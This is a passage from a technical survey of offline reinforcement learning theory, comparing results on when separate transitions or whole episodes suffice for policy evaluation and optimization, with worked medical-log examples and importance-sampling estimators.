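where $D$ is the total variation distance between the datasets that arise when $u$ is right and those that arise when $v$ is right. If $m\ge4n^2$, this distance is at most $6n^2/m+4\sqrt n\,\Delta$. The first term comes from repeated middle states and the second from the rewards. With a million middle states, $\Delta=0.001$ and 100 records of each step, $D$ is at most 0.16, and the learner loses at least 0.42 points on average. A coin toss loses 0.50.

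To get a bound for any accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to $1/4$, they add a new start state that leads to this problem with probability $4\varepsilon$ and otherwise to a chain of states that pays nothing. Most records are then useless. An expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\;\frac1{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

transitions, where $S$ is the number of states and $c$ is a constant. The bound holds with $Q^*$ in the class, Bellman completeness and a coefficient of about 2 for the best policy. (In a longer version of the example, whole episodes fail too.)

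In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ lowers the expected return by only about $\Delta$. Here it lowers the return by about 1, because the wrong action leads to a state where the learner can't tell from the log how to earn the reward. If the behaviour policy had sometimes taken $x$ and $y$, the learner would know how to earn a point in $A$ as well, and choosing wrongly between $u$ and $v$ would lower the return by only $\Delta$. This agrees with Chen and Jiang's guarantee, which assumes both completeness and all-policy coverage.

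A richer function class can also remove the difficulty. Liu, Snyder and Wei cite earlier work in which single-policy coverage is enough for linear classes, and for classes that represent the values of all policies, given suitable forms of completeness. In this example, either condition would reveal the groups. The policy that always ends with $z$ has value 0 in the middle states of $W_A$ and 1 in those of $W_B$, so a class containing its value function separates them. A linear class contains the average of any two candidates. If the two differ on which action is harmful, their average gives $x$ and $y$ the value $-\tfrac12$ in $A$. The best action in $A$ then appears to be $z$, worth 0, while in $B$ $z$ is still worth 1. The backup of this average therefore also separates the groups, and completeness requires the class to contain that backup.

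### Linear values for every policy

All-policy coverage did not help in Foster and colleagues' examples, even though the value function of every policy was linear in two known features. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, proved that learning becomes possible if the data consist of whole trajectories. Their theorem has three assumptions:

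- *Linear values.* The learner knows a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, and for every policy $\pi$ and step $h$ there are weights $\theta_h^\pi$ with $Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h^\pi$. "Every policy" means every rule that chooses the action from the current state and step alone.
- *All-policy coverage.* The all-policy concentrability coefficient is at most $C$.
- *Whole trajectories.* The data are $n$ independent episodes of a single behaviour policy, which the learner needn't know.

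If each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

$$n\approx\frac{C^4H^7d^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with high probability. The number of states does not appear. The values may also depart slightly from linearity, by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2/(C^2H^5d^2)$.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, a follow-up by Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, tightens one step of the proof and lowers the requirement to $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. With $C=10$, $d=10$, $H=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number drops from about $3\times10^{13}$ to about $3\times10^{11}$, which is still more than the number of patients at any hospital. But both formulas are upper bounds, and Tkachuk and colleagues leave open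 whether a better rate is possible.

### States where the choice hardly matters

Bellman completeness can fail even when every policy's value function is linear in the features. The 2025 follow-up gives an example of a state with two actions. One gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing later, while the other gives an immediate reward of $\tfrac12$ and leads to a state that gives the other $\tfrac12$. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so their features can be identical. If the current estimate for the later state is 0 instead of $\tfrac12$, the regression targets for the two actions are 1 and $\tfrac12$, but with identical features the regression has to give both actions the same value.

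The cause is that the choice of action makes no difference in this state. Tkachuk and colleagues measure how much it can matter by the range of a state,

$$\text{range}(s)=\sup_\pi\max_{a,a'}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a')\big],$$

which is 0 in the example. They use an observation from 2023 work by Weisz and others on online learning: if every state has a range well above zero, linear values make the whole process linear.

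A short calculation shows why. Take two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in what they do in state $s'$, and let $g$ be the difference between their values there. One step earlier, their values can differ only through the chance of reaching $s'$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^{\pi'}(s,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,g.$$

The left side is linear in the features, so

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\,\frac{\theta^\pi-\theta^{\pi'}}{g}.$$

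The transition probabilities are therefore linear in the features, and so the expected rewards are too. A process with both properties is called a linear Markov decision process. In such a process, the backup of any function is linear, so a linear class with large enough weights is Bellman complete. But the weights involve dividing by $g$. If the range of $s'$ is tiny, the weights become very large, and if the range is zero, the calculation gives no information about $P(s'\mid s,a)$.

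The solution is to skip states whose range is below a small threshold $\alpha$. In a skipped state, the behaviour policy chooses the action, and the learner adds the reward to a running total until the episode reaches an unskipped state. From one unskipped state to the next, the process behaves like a linear Markov decision process, in the sense that for any function $f$, the expected total reward along the skipped stretch plus $f$ at its end is linear in the features of the state-action pair where the stretch began.

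Letting the behaviour policy choose in a skipped state loses at most about $\alpha$ each time, or $H\alpha$ per episode. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this loss but makes the weights larger. Reducing $\alpha$ requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

### The sum over five steps

In practice, the learner always skips a state if its estimated range is below one threshold and never skips it if the range is above twice that threshold. In between, the probability of skipping falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the range increases. This gradual change is a technical convenience for the proof. The last two columns of the table show the skipping probabilities for one possible episode and the learner's current value estimates where it needs them.

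| Step | Reward | Chance of skipping the state | Estimated value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | | |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | |
| 3 | 0.5 | 100% | |
| 4 | 0.1 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0% | 0.8 |

To compute the regression target for the first state and action, the learner follows the episode past steps 2 and 3. With probability 0.6 it stops at step 4, and the total is $0.2+0.5+0.5+1.0=2.2$. With probability 0.4 it continues to step 5, and the total is $0.2+0.5+0.5+0.1+0.8=2.1$. The target is the weighted average, $0.6\times2.2+0.4\times2.1=2.16$. This calculation uses only the recorded episode, the current estimates and the skipping rule.

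If the five rows came from five different patients, their sum would be wrong, because the regression requires the average total that follows a particular first state and action. A second-step record chosen at random comes from the whole population of patients, not just those who received that first action. In the example with two hidden groups, episodes assembled this way would reach $B$ half of the time after either $u$ or $v$.

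Ordinary fitted Q-iteration doesn't need the links between transitions because it uses its estimate for the next step in place of the rest of the episode. But at a skipped state, the regression may be unable to represent the reward plus that estimate. The learner then can't calculate the sum one step at a time, so it needs data from the whole stretch.

If states almost never recur, the learner can't simulate the missing stretches from separate records either. The skipping rule also multiplies the probabilities of successive states. In the table, reaching step 5 without stopping has probability $1\times1\times0.4$, and the learner can calculate this product only if the data show which states followed one another.

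This explains why the method needs trajectories, but it doesn't prove that every method does. Foster and colleagues' lower bounds don't settle the question, because their data either contain unreachable states or end after two steps. The example with hidden groups doesn't settle it either, because it lacks all-policy coverage. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan say only that separate transitions with a behaviour policy's frequencies at every step are "likely not sufficient" for their targets.

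### Guessing what to skip

The learner doesn't know the range of any state. Calculating it directly would require the values of every policy, and learning it seems at least as hard as the original problem. Tkachuk and colleagues instead approximate the range using weight vectors. At each step, about $4d\ln\ln d+16$ well-chosen vectors are enough to approximate the range of every state to within a factor of $\sqrt{2d}$. With ten features and five steps, that is about 2,000 numbers, however many states there are.

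Their method considers every possible list:

1. Use the list to decide which states to skip, and work backwards through the recorded episodes to fit the values. At each step, keep all the weight vectors that are plausible given the data, not just the best fit.
2. Reject the list if the remaining weight vectors give very different predictions, on average, for the recorded states and actions.
3. Among the lists that pass, choose the one with the highest estimated value at the start, and act greedily on its estimates.

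With high probability, the correct list passes the test, because skipping the right states makes the regressions well behaved. An incorrect list may also pass, but this does little harm. Its estimates are then close to the true values of a policy that imitates the behaviour policy in the skipped states and chooses the best action elsewhere. If the list skips states where important decisions are made, that policy's value is low, and the last step selects another list.

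Choosing the highest estimate is normally dangerous in offline learning, as the lucky patient in the treatment example showed. All-policy coverage makes it safe here, because an estimate that is accurate on average over the log is also accurate, up to a factor of $C$, over the states that the new policy visits.

### The missing algorithm

The theorem covers the number of trajectories needed, not the computing time. Even if each of the 2,000 numbers could take only two values, there would be $2^{2000}$ lists to try. Tkachuk and colleagues knew of no efficient way to carry out the search and left open whether one exists. The follow-up also reports no efficient method. It identifies one obstacle, which is that the products of skipping probabilities make the set of lists and estimates that pass the test non-convex, so standard optimization methods are not guaranteed to find the best one.

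For online learning where every policy has linear values, *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm that needs no simulator. It requires deterministic transitions, but rewards and starting states may be random. Earlier online methods needed an intractable optimization or an oracle, a subroutine assumed to solve a hard subproblem. Other methods ran efficiently but needed a simulator that could return to states already visited.

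The algorithm also depends on keeping episodes whole. After each episode, it finds the last step at which the state-action pair was unfamiliar and records the total reward from there on. All the later states are familiar, and the algorithm no longer changes its choices in familiar states, so the recorded total remains a valid estimate for the current policy. An offline learner can't do the same, because its episodes end with actions chosen by the behaviour policy rather than by its own policy.

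*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) shows that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard if only the policies in a given class have linear values. Computationally efficient learning is therefore unlikely in general under this assumption, which is slightly weaker than requiring every policy to have linear values. The result doesn't apply under the stronger assumption, where it remains open whether offline learning can be computationally efficient.

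Another practical limitation is that the theorem requires a single behaviour policy. Tkachuk and colleagues point out that no single policy may cover the environment well, and that their result doesn't immediately extend to data from a mixture of policies. If a log pools the patients of one doctor who treats everybody and another who treats nobody, what happens after a patient's first visit depends on the doctor as well as on the patient's condition and treatment. The average total over a skipped stretch is then no longer the one the theorem describes.

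### Two transitions from the same policy

Pooled data can also be an advantage if the log shows which records share a policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei propose a third format, called double policy sampling, in which each record contains two independent transitions collected from a policy drawn at random from a fixed population. The two transitions come from separate episodes, so the record doesn't follow any one episode from step to step. In a medical log, for example, a record would pair visits by two different patients of the same doctor.

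The format is useful in environments with low Bellman rank, a condition from the theory of online learning. For a candidate function $f$, define its average Bellman error under a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal E(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[f(s,a)-r-\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big].$$

This error is zero for $Q^*$ under every policy. The Bellman rank is at most $d$ if the error has the form $X(\pi)^\top W(f)$, where $X(\pi)$ and $W(f)$ are lists of $d$ numbers. Then, if $f$ has small errors under enough different policies, its error under the best policy must also be small, even if the class isn't Bellman complete.

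Single transitions make these errors hard to measure. Suppose two doctors each contribute half of the records, and a candidate's error is $+1$ under the first doctor's policy and $-1$ under the second's. The average error over the pooled log is 0, the same as for the correct function. Squaring the gap for each transition prevents the cancellation but adds the variance of the next state's value, which is the double-sampling problem again.

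With two independent transitions from the same doctor, the learner can multiply their gaps. The average product is $1\times1=1$ for the first doctor and $(-1)\times(-1)=1$ for the second, so the candidate's overall score is 1, while the correct function scores 0. This method requires only that both transitions are known to come from the same doctor. It doesn't require either doctor's policy or two next states from the same state and action.

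From $n$ such pairs, the learner keeps every candidate whose average product is at most $H^2\sqrt{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)/(2n)}$. How much this says about the best policy $\pi^*$ depends on a different measure of coverage,

$$\underline C=X(\pi^*)^\top\Sigma^{\dagger}X(\pi^*),\qquad\Sigma=\mathbb E_\pi\big[X(\pi)X(\pi)^\top\big],$$

where the average is over the population of policies and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is the (generalized) inverse of $\Sigma$. If $X$ is a single number, equal to 1 or −1 for the recorded policies and 2 for the best one, then $\underline C=4$. With high probability, the squared average Bellman error of every remaining candidate under the best policy is at most of order $\underline C$ times the threshold.

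An accurate value estimate is still not always enough to choose a policy, as the example with hidden groups shows. One further condition that closes this gap is a clear difference $\Delta$ between the best and second-best action in every state. Combining the paper's bounds then gives a requirement of order

$$\frac{\underline C^2H^8\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\Delta^4\varepsilon^4}$$

pairs, so halving the permitted error takes 16 times as much data.

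Liu, Snyder and Wei also prove that the pairing can exponentially reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Their example uses a log generated by a single policy that picks actions at random. Jia and colleagues proved that any learner needs on the order of $2^H$ separate transitions from this log. The same transitions could have come from a population of policies, each with a fixed list of actions, one for each step. With one transition per policy, the data are indistinguishable from the original log, so the problem is just as hard. With two transitions per policy, $\underline C$ is at most $2H^4$, and a polynomial number of pairs is enough.

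Pairing does not help, however, if one policy generated all the data, because any two independent transitions then already form a pair and $\Sigma$ contains information about only that policy. To benefit from pairing, a hospital would need records from many doctors with different habits, and would have to note which doctor treated each patient.

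## When whole episodes are still not enough

The positive result of Tkachuk and colleagues assumes that every policy has a linear value function. Jia and colleagues proved that, with only realizability and ordinary coverage, whole trajectories are not enough to estimate the value of a given target policy. Their environments have two actions and two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The data are complete episodes from a single behaviour policy, and the target policy's concentrability coefficient is of order $H^3$. Even so, any method needs a number of episodes exponential in $H$.

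The proof starts with a problem for which admissible data are inadequate. Admissible data are separate transitions that occur as often as they would under a behaviour policy. The proof then modifies the environment so that whole episodes provide almost no information beyond what the separate transitions provide.

### Coverage in a merged model

Xie and Jiang's algorithm merges states that the candidate functions don't distinguish and averages over their records. Jia and colleagues show that no algorithm given separate transitions can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The data must therefore cover the target policy in the merged model, not only in the real environment.

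To make this precise, sort the states of each step into groups. Let $\pi$ be a target policy that takes the same action throughout a group, and let $P_h(g'\mid s,a)$ be the chance that the next state lies in group $g'$. The merged model moves from group $g$ to group $g'$ with probability

$$\bar P_h(g'\mid g)=\frac{\sum_{s\in g}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))\,P_h(g'\mid s,\pi(s))}{\sum_{s\in g}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))}.$$

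This is an average over the group's states, weighted by how often the data contain each of them with the target policy's action. Running the target policy in this model gives a merged occupancy $\bar w_h(g)$. The aggregated concentrability coefficient compares that occupancy with the data:

$$\bar C_\varepsilon=\max_h\,\max_{\mathcal I}\;\frac{\sum_{g\in\mathcal I}\bar w_h(g)}{\sum_{g\in\mathcal I}\sum_{s\in g}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))},$$

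where $\mathcal I$ ranges over the sets of groups at step $h$ whose total merged occupancy is at least $\varepsilon$. The threshold leaves out groups that the merged model visits too rarely to affect the estimate.

The merged coefficient is infinite in Foster and colleagues' first example, because the merged model visits $Z$ and no record begins there. It can also be smaller than the ordinary coefficient. If no candidate distinguishes any of the states at a step, they form a single group, and the coefficient there depends only on how often the data contain the target policy's action at that step, even if some of the states are missing from the log.

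For policy evaluation, the merged coefficient supplies the condition between ordinary and pushforward coverage that Xie and Jiang had left open. Jia and colleagues adapt the algorithm and prove that it needs a sample of order

$$\frac{\bar C\,H^6\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $\bar C$ is the largest merged coefficient for any two candidates, with groups formed by rounding their values and a threshold of $\varepsilon^2/H^2$. It is never larger than the pushforward coefficient. Their lower bound grows like $\bar C_\varepsilon/\varepsilon$, so the two bounds agree about the role of coverage but leave a wide gap in the dependence on accuracy.

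The candidate functions are still useful, although merging causes the difficulty. Without them, evaluation can be intractable even from whole trajectories with good pushforward coverage.

### Three states and forty steps

A merged coefficient can be exponentially larger than the ordinary one in a very small environment. At every step of Jia and colleagues' example there are three states and two actions, which we can call "move" and "wait":

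- Moving leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3.
- Waiting leaves the state unchanged with probability $1/2$ and otherwise leads to state 3.
- State 3 is permanent.

With $H=40$, an episode has a 48.75% chance of starting in state 1, 1.25% in state 2 and 50% in state 3. The target policy always moves. The behaviour policy moves with probability $1/H^2$, or one time in 1,600, and otherwise waits. The candidate functions don't distinguish state 1 from state 2, so these two form a group.

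Ordinary coverage is polynomial in $H$. After two moves the target policy stays in state 3, where at least half of the data are at every step. The worst ratio occurs in state 2 at the second step. The target policy is there with probability 48.75%, compared with 0.66% of the data, and only one in 1,600 of those records contains a move. The coefficient is therefore about 119,000, while $H^3$ is 64,000. For every policy, the coefficient is at most $8H^3=512{,}000$, because the chance of still being in the group at step $h$ is at most $2^{-(h-1)}$, which is close to the rate at which the data thin out.

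In the merged model the target policy stays much longer.

| Step | Target policy in the group, in reality | Target policy in the group, merged model | Data in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 48.75% | 48.75% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 47% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 0% | 7.7% | about $2^{-40}$ |

The error arises because the merged model does not keep track of earlier moves. After one move, an episode that is still in the group must be in state 2, so the next move takes it out. But the merged model uses the group's average, and nearly all of the group's records come from state 1, where a move stays inside the group. This remains true at every step because waiting keeps the proportion of the two states roughly constant. The model therefore gives the target policy a 93% to 97.5% chance of staying in the group each time it moves.

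At step 40, the merged occupancy is about 0.077, and Jia and colleagues' general formula gives a lower bound of 0.026. Only about one record in a trillion in the data falls there, and only one in 1,600 of those contains a move. The merged coefficient is therefore about $1.3\times10^{14}$. Even their simplified lower bound, $2^{H-7}$, gives 8.6 billion, which is too large to be practical.

### A reward the data almost never contain

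This shows only that the merged model is wrong. To prove that every algorithm fails, Jia and colleagues construct two versions of the example in which the target policy has different values but the data are nearly identical.

With a small table, this can easily be done by placing a reward of $+1$ in one version and $-1$ in the other on a state that the target policy visits often but the data rarely contain. The learner then needs a record of that state to tell the versions apart. Here the poorly covered group is at step 40, and the real target policy never visits it, so a reward there wouldn't by itself affect the policy's value. The construction therefore has to carry the difference back to the first steps.

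It does this by adding two outcomes, a win worth 1 and a loss worth $-1$, after which the episode gives no more reward. Each ordinary transition has a total probability of $2/H$ of leading to a win or a loss. Moving in the group at step 40 gives a small reward, positive in one version and negative in the other. The construction then works backwards from that step, adjusting the chances of winning and losing so that states 1 and 2 always have equal values.

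Suppose that 95% of the group's records with a move come from state 1, and that in the positive version the group is worth 0.01 at the next step. Leaving aside the small reduction from the factor $1-2/H$, moving from state 1 leads to something worth 0.01, and moving from state 2 leads to something worth 0. The average over the records is 0.0095. To give both states this value, state 2 gets a chance of winning that exceeds its chance of losing by 0.0095, and state 1 gets a chance of losing that exceeds its chance of winning by 0.0005. Over the whole group, the adjustments cancel:

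$$0.05\times0.0095-0.95\times0.0005=0.$$

In the negative version all the signs are reversed, and the group's overall frequencies of wins and losses are the same.

The target policy is always in state 2 after its first move from state 1, so it wins more often than it loses in the positive version and less often in the negative one. A learner who could identify the records from state 2 would see this. To prevent that, the construction replaces each state with a huge number of distinct observations, assigned to states 1 and 2 at random. Observations almost never recur, and the candidate functions reveal only which group an observation belongs to.

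For $H=40$ and $\varepsilon=1/15$, the proof requires more than 600 billion samples, each with one transition for every step. The two possible values differ by at most about $\varepsilon/H$, or 0.0017, so even someone who could run the target policy would need on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to tell them apart, but that number is polynomial in $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

### Breaking the links inside an episode

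Whole episodes are enough to solve this version of the problem. If an episode begins in the group and the behaviour policy moves twice in a row, the second move starts from state 2 unless the episode has already left the group. Comparing wins and losses after such pairs of moves identifies the version. At $H=40$, the behaviour policy moves at both of the first two steps in one episode out of 2.56 million, but this frequency is $1/H^4$, so the number of episodes needed remains polynomial in $H$.

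Jia and colleagues therefore add a way of losing track of the state. They replace each step except the last with $K$ copies:

1. In the first $K-1$ copies, one action keeps the state as it is. The other discards it and draws a new one from the behaviour policy's own state distribution for that step. Neither action earns a reward.
2. In the last copy, the original actions, rewards and transitions apply.
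3. The target policy always keeps its state, so it passes through the copies unchanged and its value stays the same.
4. The behaviour policy tosses a coin in each of the first $K-1$ copies, and acts as before in the last.

Redrawing from the log's distribution leaves that distribution unchanged, so every copy has the same state frequencies as the original step. The target policy's coefficient at most doubles, because the behaviour policy takes the "keep" action half the time. Other policies can increase the coefficient more by redrawing until they reach a particular state. But they have only $K-1$ attempts at each step, so the coefficient increases by at most a factor of order $KH$.

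A link between two original steps survives only if the coin comes up "keep" in all $K-1$ copies. With $H=40$ and $K=41$, this has probability $2^{-40}$ at each step. Only one episode in 28 billion contains a surviving link, although every episode is a complete and correctly recorded trajectory of 1,600 steps.

Jia and colleagues prove this by building such episodes from admissible data. They start with a recorded first state and toss the coins. Whenever a redraw comes up, they insert the starting state of an unused record for that step. In the last copy, they use the action, reward and next state from the record whose starting state was inserted most recently, and continue from there. As long as every step has at least one redraw, the resulting episode has exactly the same distribution as a real one. An algorithm that needed only a moderate number of trajectories could therefore solve the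 original problem from separate transitions, using $K$ records per step for each episode, which the earlier lower bound rules out.

The number of copies has to grow with the size of the dataset, since a learner with enough episodes will eventually find some surviving links. Keeping the links hidden even in exponentially many episodes requires $K$ proportional to $H$, which makes the new environment about $H^2$ steps long. In terms of the new environment's length $L$, the bound then grows like $2^{c\sqrt L}$ for some constant $c$, which is slower than $2^L$ but faster than any polynomial.

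### An environment built around its log

The main objections to Foster and colleagues' examples don't apply to these data, because the log comes from one behaviour policy and records every step of each episode from its real start.

The environment is less realistic. In a hospital, the redraw action would be a treatment that replaces the patient's condition with that of a random patient at the same visit, drawn from exactly the distribution that the doctors' own policy produces. In real processes, the past does lose influence. A customer's mood during one visit to a shop, for example, may have little effect on a visit a year later. But in this construction, whether the past keeps its influence depends on the action. The target policy preserves the state perfectly through any number of copies, while the redraw action erases it at once, and the log almost never contains a long stretch of the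 target policy's behaviour.

The last of these conditions is the most plausible. A concentrability coefficient measures coverage one step at a time. A behaviour policy can choose the same action as the target policy half of the time at every step, which sounds like good coverage, but follow it through 40 consecutive steps only about once in a trillion episodes. Because the target policy is deterministic here, if a reasonable share of the recorded episodes had followed it from beginning to end, averaging their returns would give its value without a value function.

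Assigning observations to states at random is a strong assumption. The learner sees every observation in full, but nothing in an observation indicates whether it belongs to state 1 or state 2. In medical records, two conditions that respond differently to treatment would usually differ in some measurement, and a learner could look for patterns in the outcomes even if its candidate value functions didn't account for them. The theorem doesn't rule out success in such cases. Jia and colleagues also caution that the result concerns the worst case, and ask which mild assumptions would let a learner benefit from trajectories.

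So the theorem is weak evidence that evaluation from a particular hospital's log will fail, but it does show that nobody can prove a polynomial bound from complete episodes, ordinary coverage and realizability of the target policy's value function alone.

### Choosing a policy

Jia and colleagues prove their bound for evaluation and leave policy optimization open. Liu, Snyder and Wei use the same technique to prove a lower bound for optimization under single-policy coverage. They start from their example with two hidden groups of middle states. In that example, the learner has to find out which first action leads to $B$, and can do so from a single complete episode.

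The construction adds more layers of middle states, with two actions in each state. The first action keeps the episode in its hidden group and gives zero reward. The second sends it to a random state from both groups combined and gives a reward of −2. The optimal policy always takes the first action, while the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2.

With horizon $H$, there are $H-4$ such layers, so an episode connects the first action to the final state with probability $2^{-(H-4)}$. For $H=24$, this is about one in a million. In all the other episodes, the final state is independent of the first action, just as it is when the records are separate transitions. The learner is then back to comparing the two nearly equal rewards of the first actions or waiting for middle states to recur. It needs at least

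$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\,\min\left\{2^H,\;\sqrt S,\;\frac1{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

trajectories, where $\Delta$ is the difference between those rewards and $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is a polynomial in $H$. The best policy's coefficient is at most 4, and the class still contains $Q^*$ and is still Bellman complete. Every candidate gives the two new actions the values 1 and $-1$, so the additional layers reveal nothing about the groups.

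This log is even less like one produced by competent people. Over 20 layers, the behaviour policy loses 20 points on average by tossing coins, while the best policy earns about 1.5 in total. If the behaviour policy had chosen the action with no penalty nine times in ten, 12% of the episodes that reached the middle layers would have kept their link, and the learner would have needed only about eight such episodes on average to find one with its link intact. The best policy's coefficient would have changed only from 4 to about 2.2, so per-step coverage is a poor guide to how much the links are worth.

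### Which value functions the class contains

None of this contradicts the positive theorem. Neither the task nor coverage explains the difference between the results. Tkachuk and colleagues choose a policy and Jia and colleagues evaluate one, but the 2025 follow-up by Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan proves that trajectories are also enough for evaluation under the same assumptions. As for coverage, every policy has a polynomial coverage coefficient in Jia and colleagues' environments.

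The decisive difference is that, in Jia and colleagues' example, only the target policy's value function is linear when the two candidates are used as features. Requiring other policies' value functions to be linear in those features too would reveal the hidden states.

In the earlier example, the group is worth 0.01 at the next step if the policy keeps moving. A different policy might move now, wait at the next step and then move for the rest of the episode. Waiting keeps an episode in the group only half of the time, so under this policy the group is worth about 0.0053 at the next step, and moving from state 1 is worth $0.0053-0.0005=0.0048$. Moving from state 2 is still worth 0.0095, because it leads out of the group and its value comes entirely from the additional wins. A linear function would have to give both states the same value if their features were the same, so features that can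 represent this policy's values must separate the states. Once the learner can separate them, the original example is a table with a handful of states at each step, and even separate transitions are enough.

The following table compares the results. "No" means that any guarantee polynomial in the coverage coefficient, the horizon and the complexity of the function class must also depend on the number of states.

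| Result | Task | Data | Coverage | Value functions | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang | Optimization | Separate transitions | All-policy | $Q^*$ in a Bellman-complete class | Yes |
| Foster and colleagues | Both | Separate transitions | All-policy | Linear for every policy | No |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | Optimization | Whole episodes | All-policy | Linear for every policy | Yes |
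| Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan | Evaluation | Whole episodes | All-policy | Linear for every policy | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues, lower bound | Evaluation | Whole episodes | All-policy | Realizable for the target policy only | No |
| Jia and colleagues, upper bound | Evaluation | Separate transitions | Target policy, in the merged model | Realizable for the target policy only | Yes |
| Liu, Snyder and Wei | Optimization | Whole episodes | Best policy only | $Q^*$ in a Bellman-complete class | No |

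Whole episodes are enough to evaluate a policy when every policy's value function is linear, but not when we assume only that the target policy's value function is realizable. For optimization with a Bellman-complete class, separate transitions are enough if the data covers all policies. If the data covers only the best policy, even whole episodes may not be enough.

The table omits the case where the learner chooses a policy from whole episodes with all-policy coverage and knows only that its class contains $Q^*$. Jia and colleagues' example doesn't settle this case, because its class contains the value function of a fixed target policy, which need not be optimal. Liu, Snyder and Wei's example doesn't either, because it depends on two final actions that never appear in the log.

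## Estimating the value of a policy that did not collect the data

Jia and colleagues' exponential lower bound means no method can always evaluate a target policy from a moderate number of episodes. But with enough whole episodes, one method works without a value function or a Markov state. It requires only that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take, and that the evaluator knows how often it takes each one.

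### Weighting whole episodes

Some recorded episodes are more likely under the target policy $\pi$ than under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, and others are less likely. Trajectory importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each episode's return by the ratio of its two probabilities. Both probabilities contain the same transition probabilities of the environment, which cancel, so only the action probabilities remain:

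$$\rho=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho^{(i)}G^{(i)},$$

where $G^{(i)}$ is the return of episode $i$. The estimate is correct on average.

Suppose the treatment example lasts for 20 visits, the doctors decide by a coin toss each time, and the target policy always treats. The ratio is 2 at every visit with treatment and 0 at every visit without it. A patient's weight is therefore $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ if the doctors treated at all 20 visits, and 0 otherwise. The true value of always treating is about 93 points. In a log of 10,000 patients, there is a 99% chance that nobody was treated at every visit, in which case the estimate is 0. If one patient was, the estimate is typically around 9,700.

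The squared ratio at one visit averages $\tfrac12\times4+\tfrac12\times0=2$, so the variance of the weight after $H$ visits is $2^H-1$. The variance is 1 after one visit, 31 after five, 1,023 after ten and more than a million after 20. This growth is called the curse of horizon. Jiang and Xie stress that it affects even the evaluation of a single policy and seems out of proportion to the difficulty of the problem. In the example, 10,000 patients provide roughly 2,500 records of each condition and action at most visits, which is plenty for estimating how the treatment works.

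The average squared weight grows more slowly if the policies are similar. If the target policy treats with probability 60% instead of 100%, the squared ratio averages only 1.04 per visit. The average squared weight is then 2.2 after 20 visits, but it still reaches about 2,550 after 200.

A simple improvement is to weight each reward separately, using only the ratios up to that visit, since later actions can't affect an earlier reward. This reduces the variance in the 20-visit example by a factor of about 40, but the last reward still has a weight of either 0 or $2^{20}$. Another variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which reduces variance but introduces some bias, and the estimate is undefined when every weight is zero.

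### Weighting single transitions

The product of ratios keeps track of everything that happened earlier in the episode. If the state is Markov, most of that is irrelevant, because the reward at a visit depends only on the patient's condition and treatment at that visit. It is enough to correct how often each state-action pair occurs:

$$\mu_t(s,a)=\frac{w_t^\pi(s,a)}{w_t^{\pi_b}(s,a)},\qquad \hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mu_t\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\big)\,r_t^{(i)}.$$

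The largest value of this occupancy ratio is the target policy's concentrability coefficient for the log. In the 20-visit example, it is only 3.3. In the long run, 83% of patients are in good condition if they are always treated, compared with 50% under the coin toss, so the ratio for the condition is $5/3$. The coin toss treats patients half the time, so including the treatment doubles the ratio.

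The evaluator has to estimate the ratio. In a small environment, this is possible one visit at a time, because the ratio for a state is the average of the previous visit's ratios over the transitions that lead to it:

$$\frac{w_{t+1}^\pi(s')}{w_{t+1}^{\pi_b}(s')}=\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\big[\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\,\big|\,s_{t+1}=s'\big].$$

At the second visit, 30% of patients are in good condition. Five in six of them received treatment at the first visit and have a ratio of 2, while the rest have a ratio of 0. Their average ratio is $5/3$, as before. Each step of this calculation uses only single transitions, so it doesn't need the links between visits, and admissible data are enough.

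For processes that never end, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* weighting by the ratio of the target policy's long-run state distribution to the behaviour policy's, and showed how to learn this ratio from the behaviour policy's trajectories alone. The ratio is finite only if the log covers the states the target policy visits. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of estimator to AI agents' operational logs.

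### The best possible accuracy

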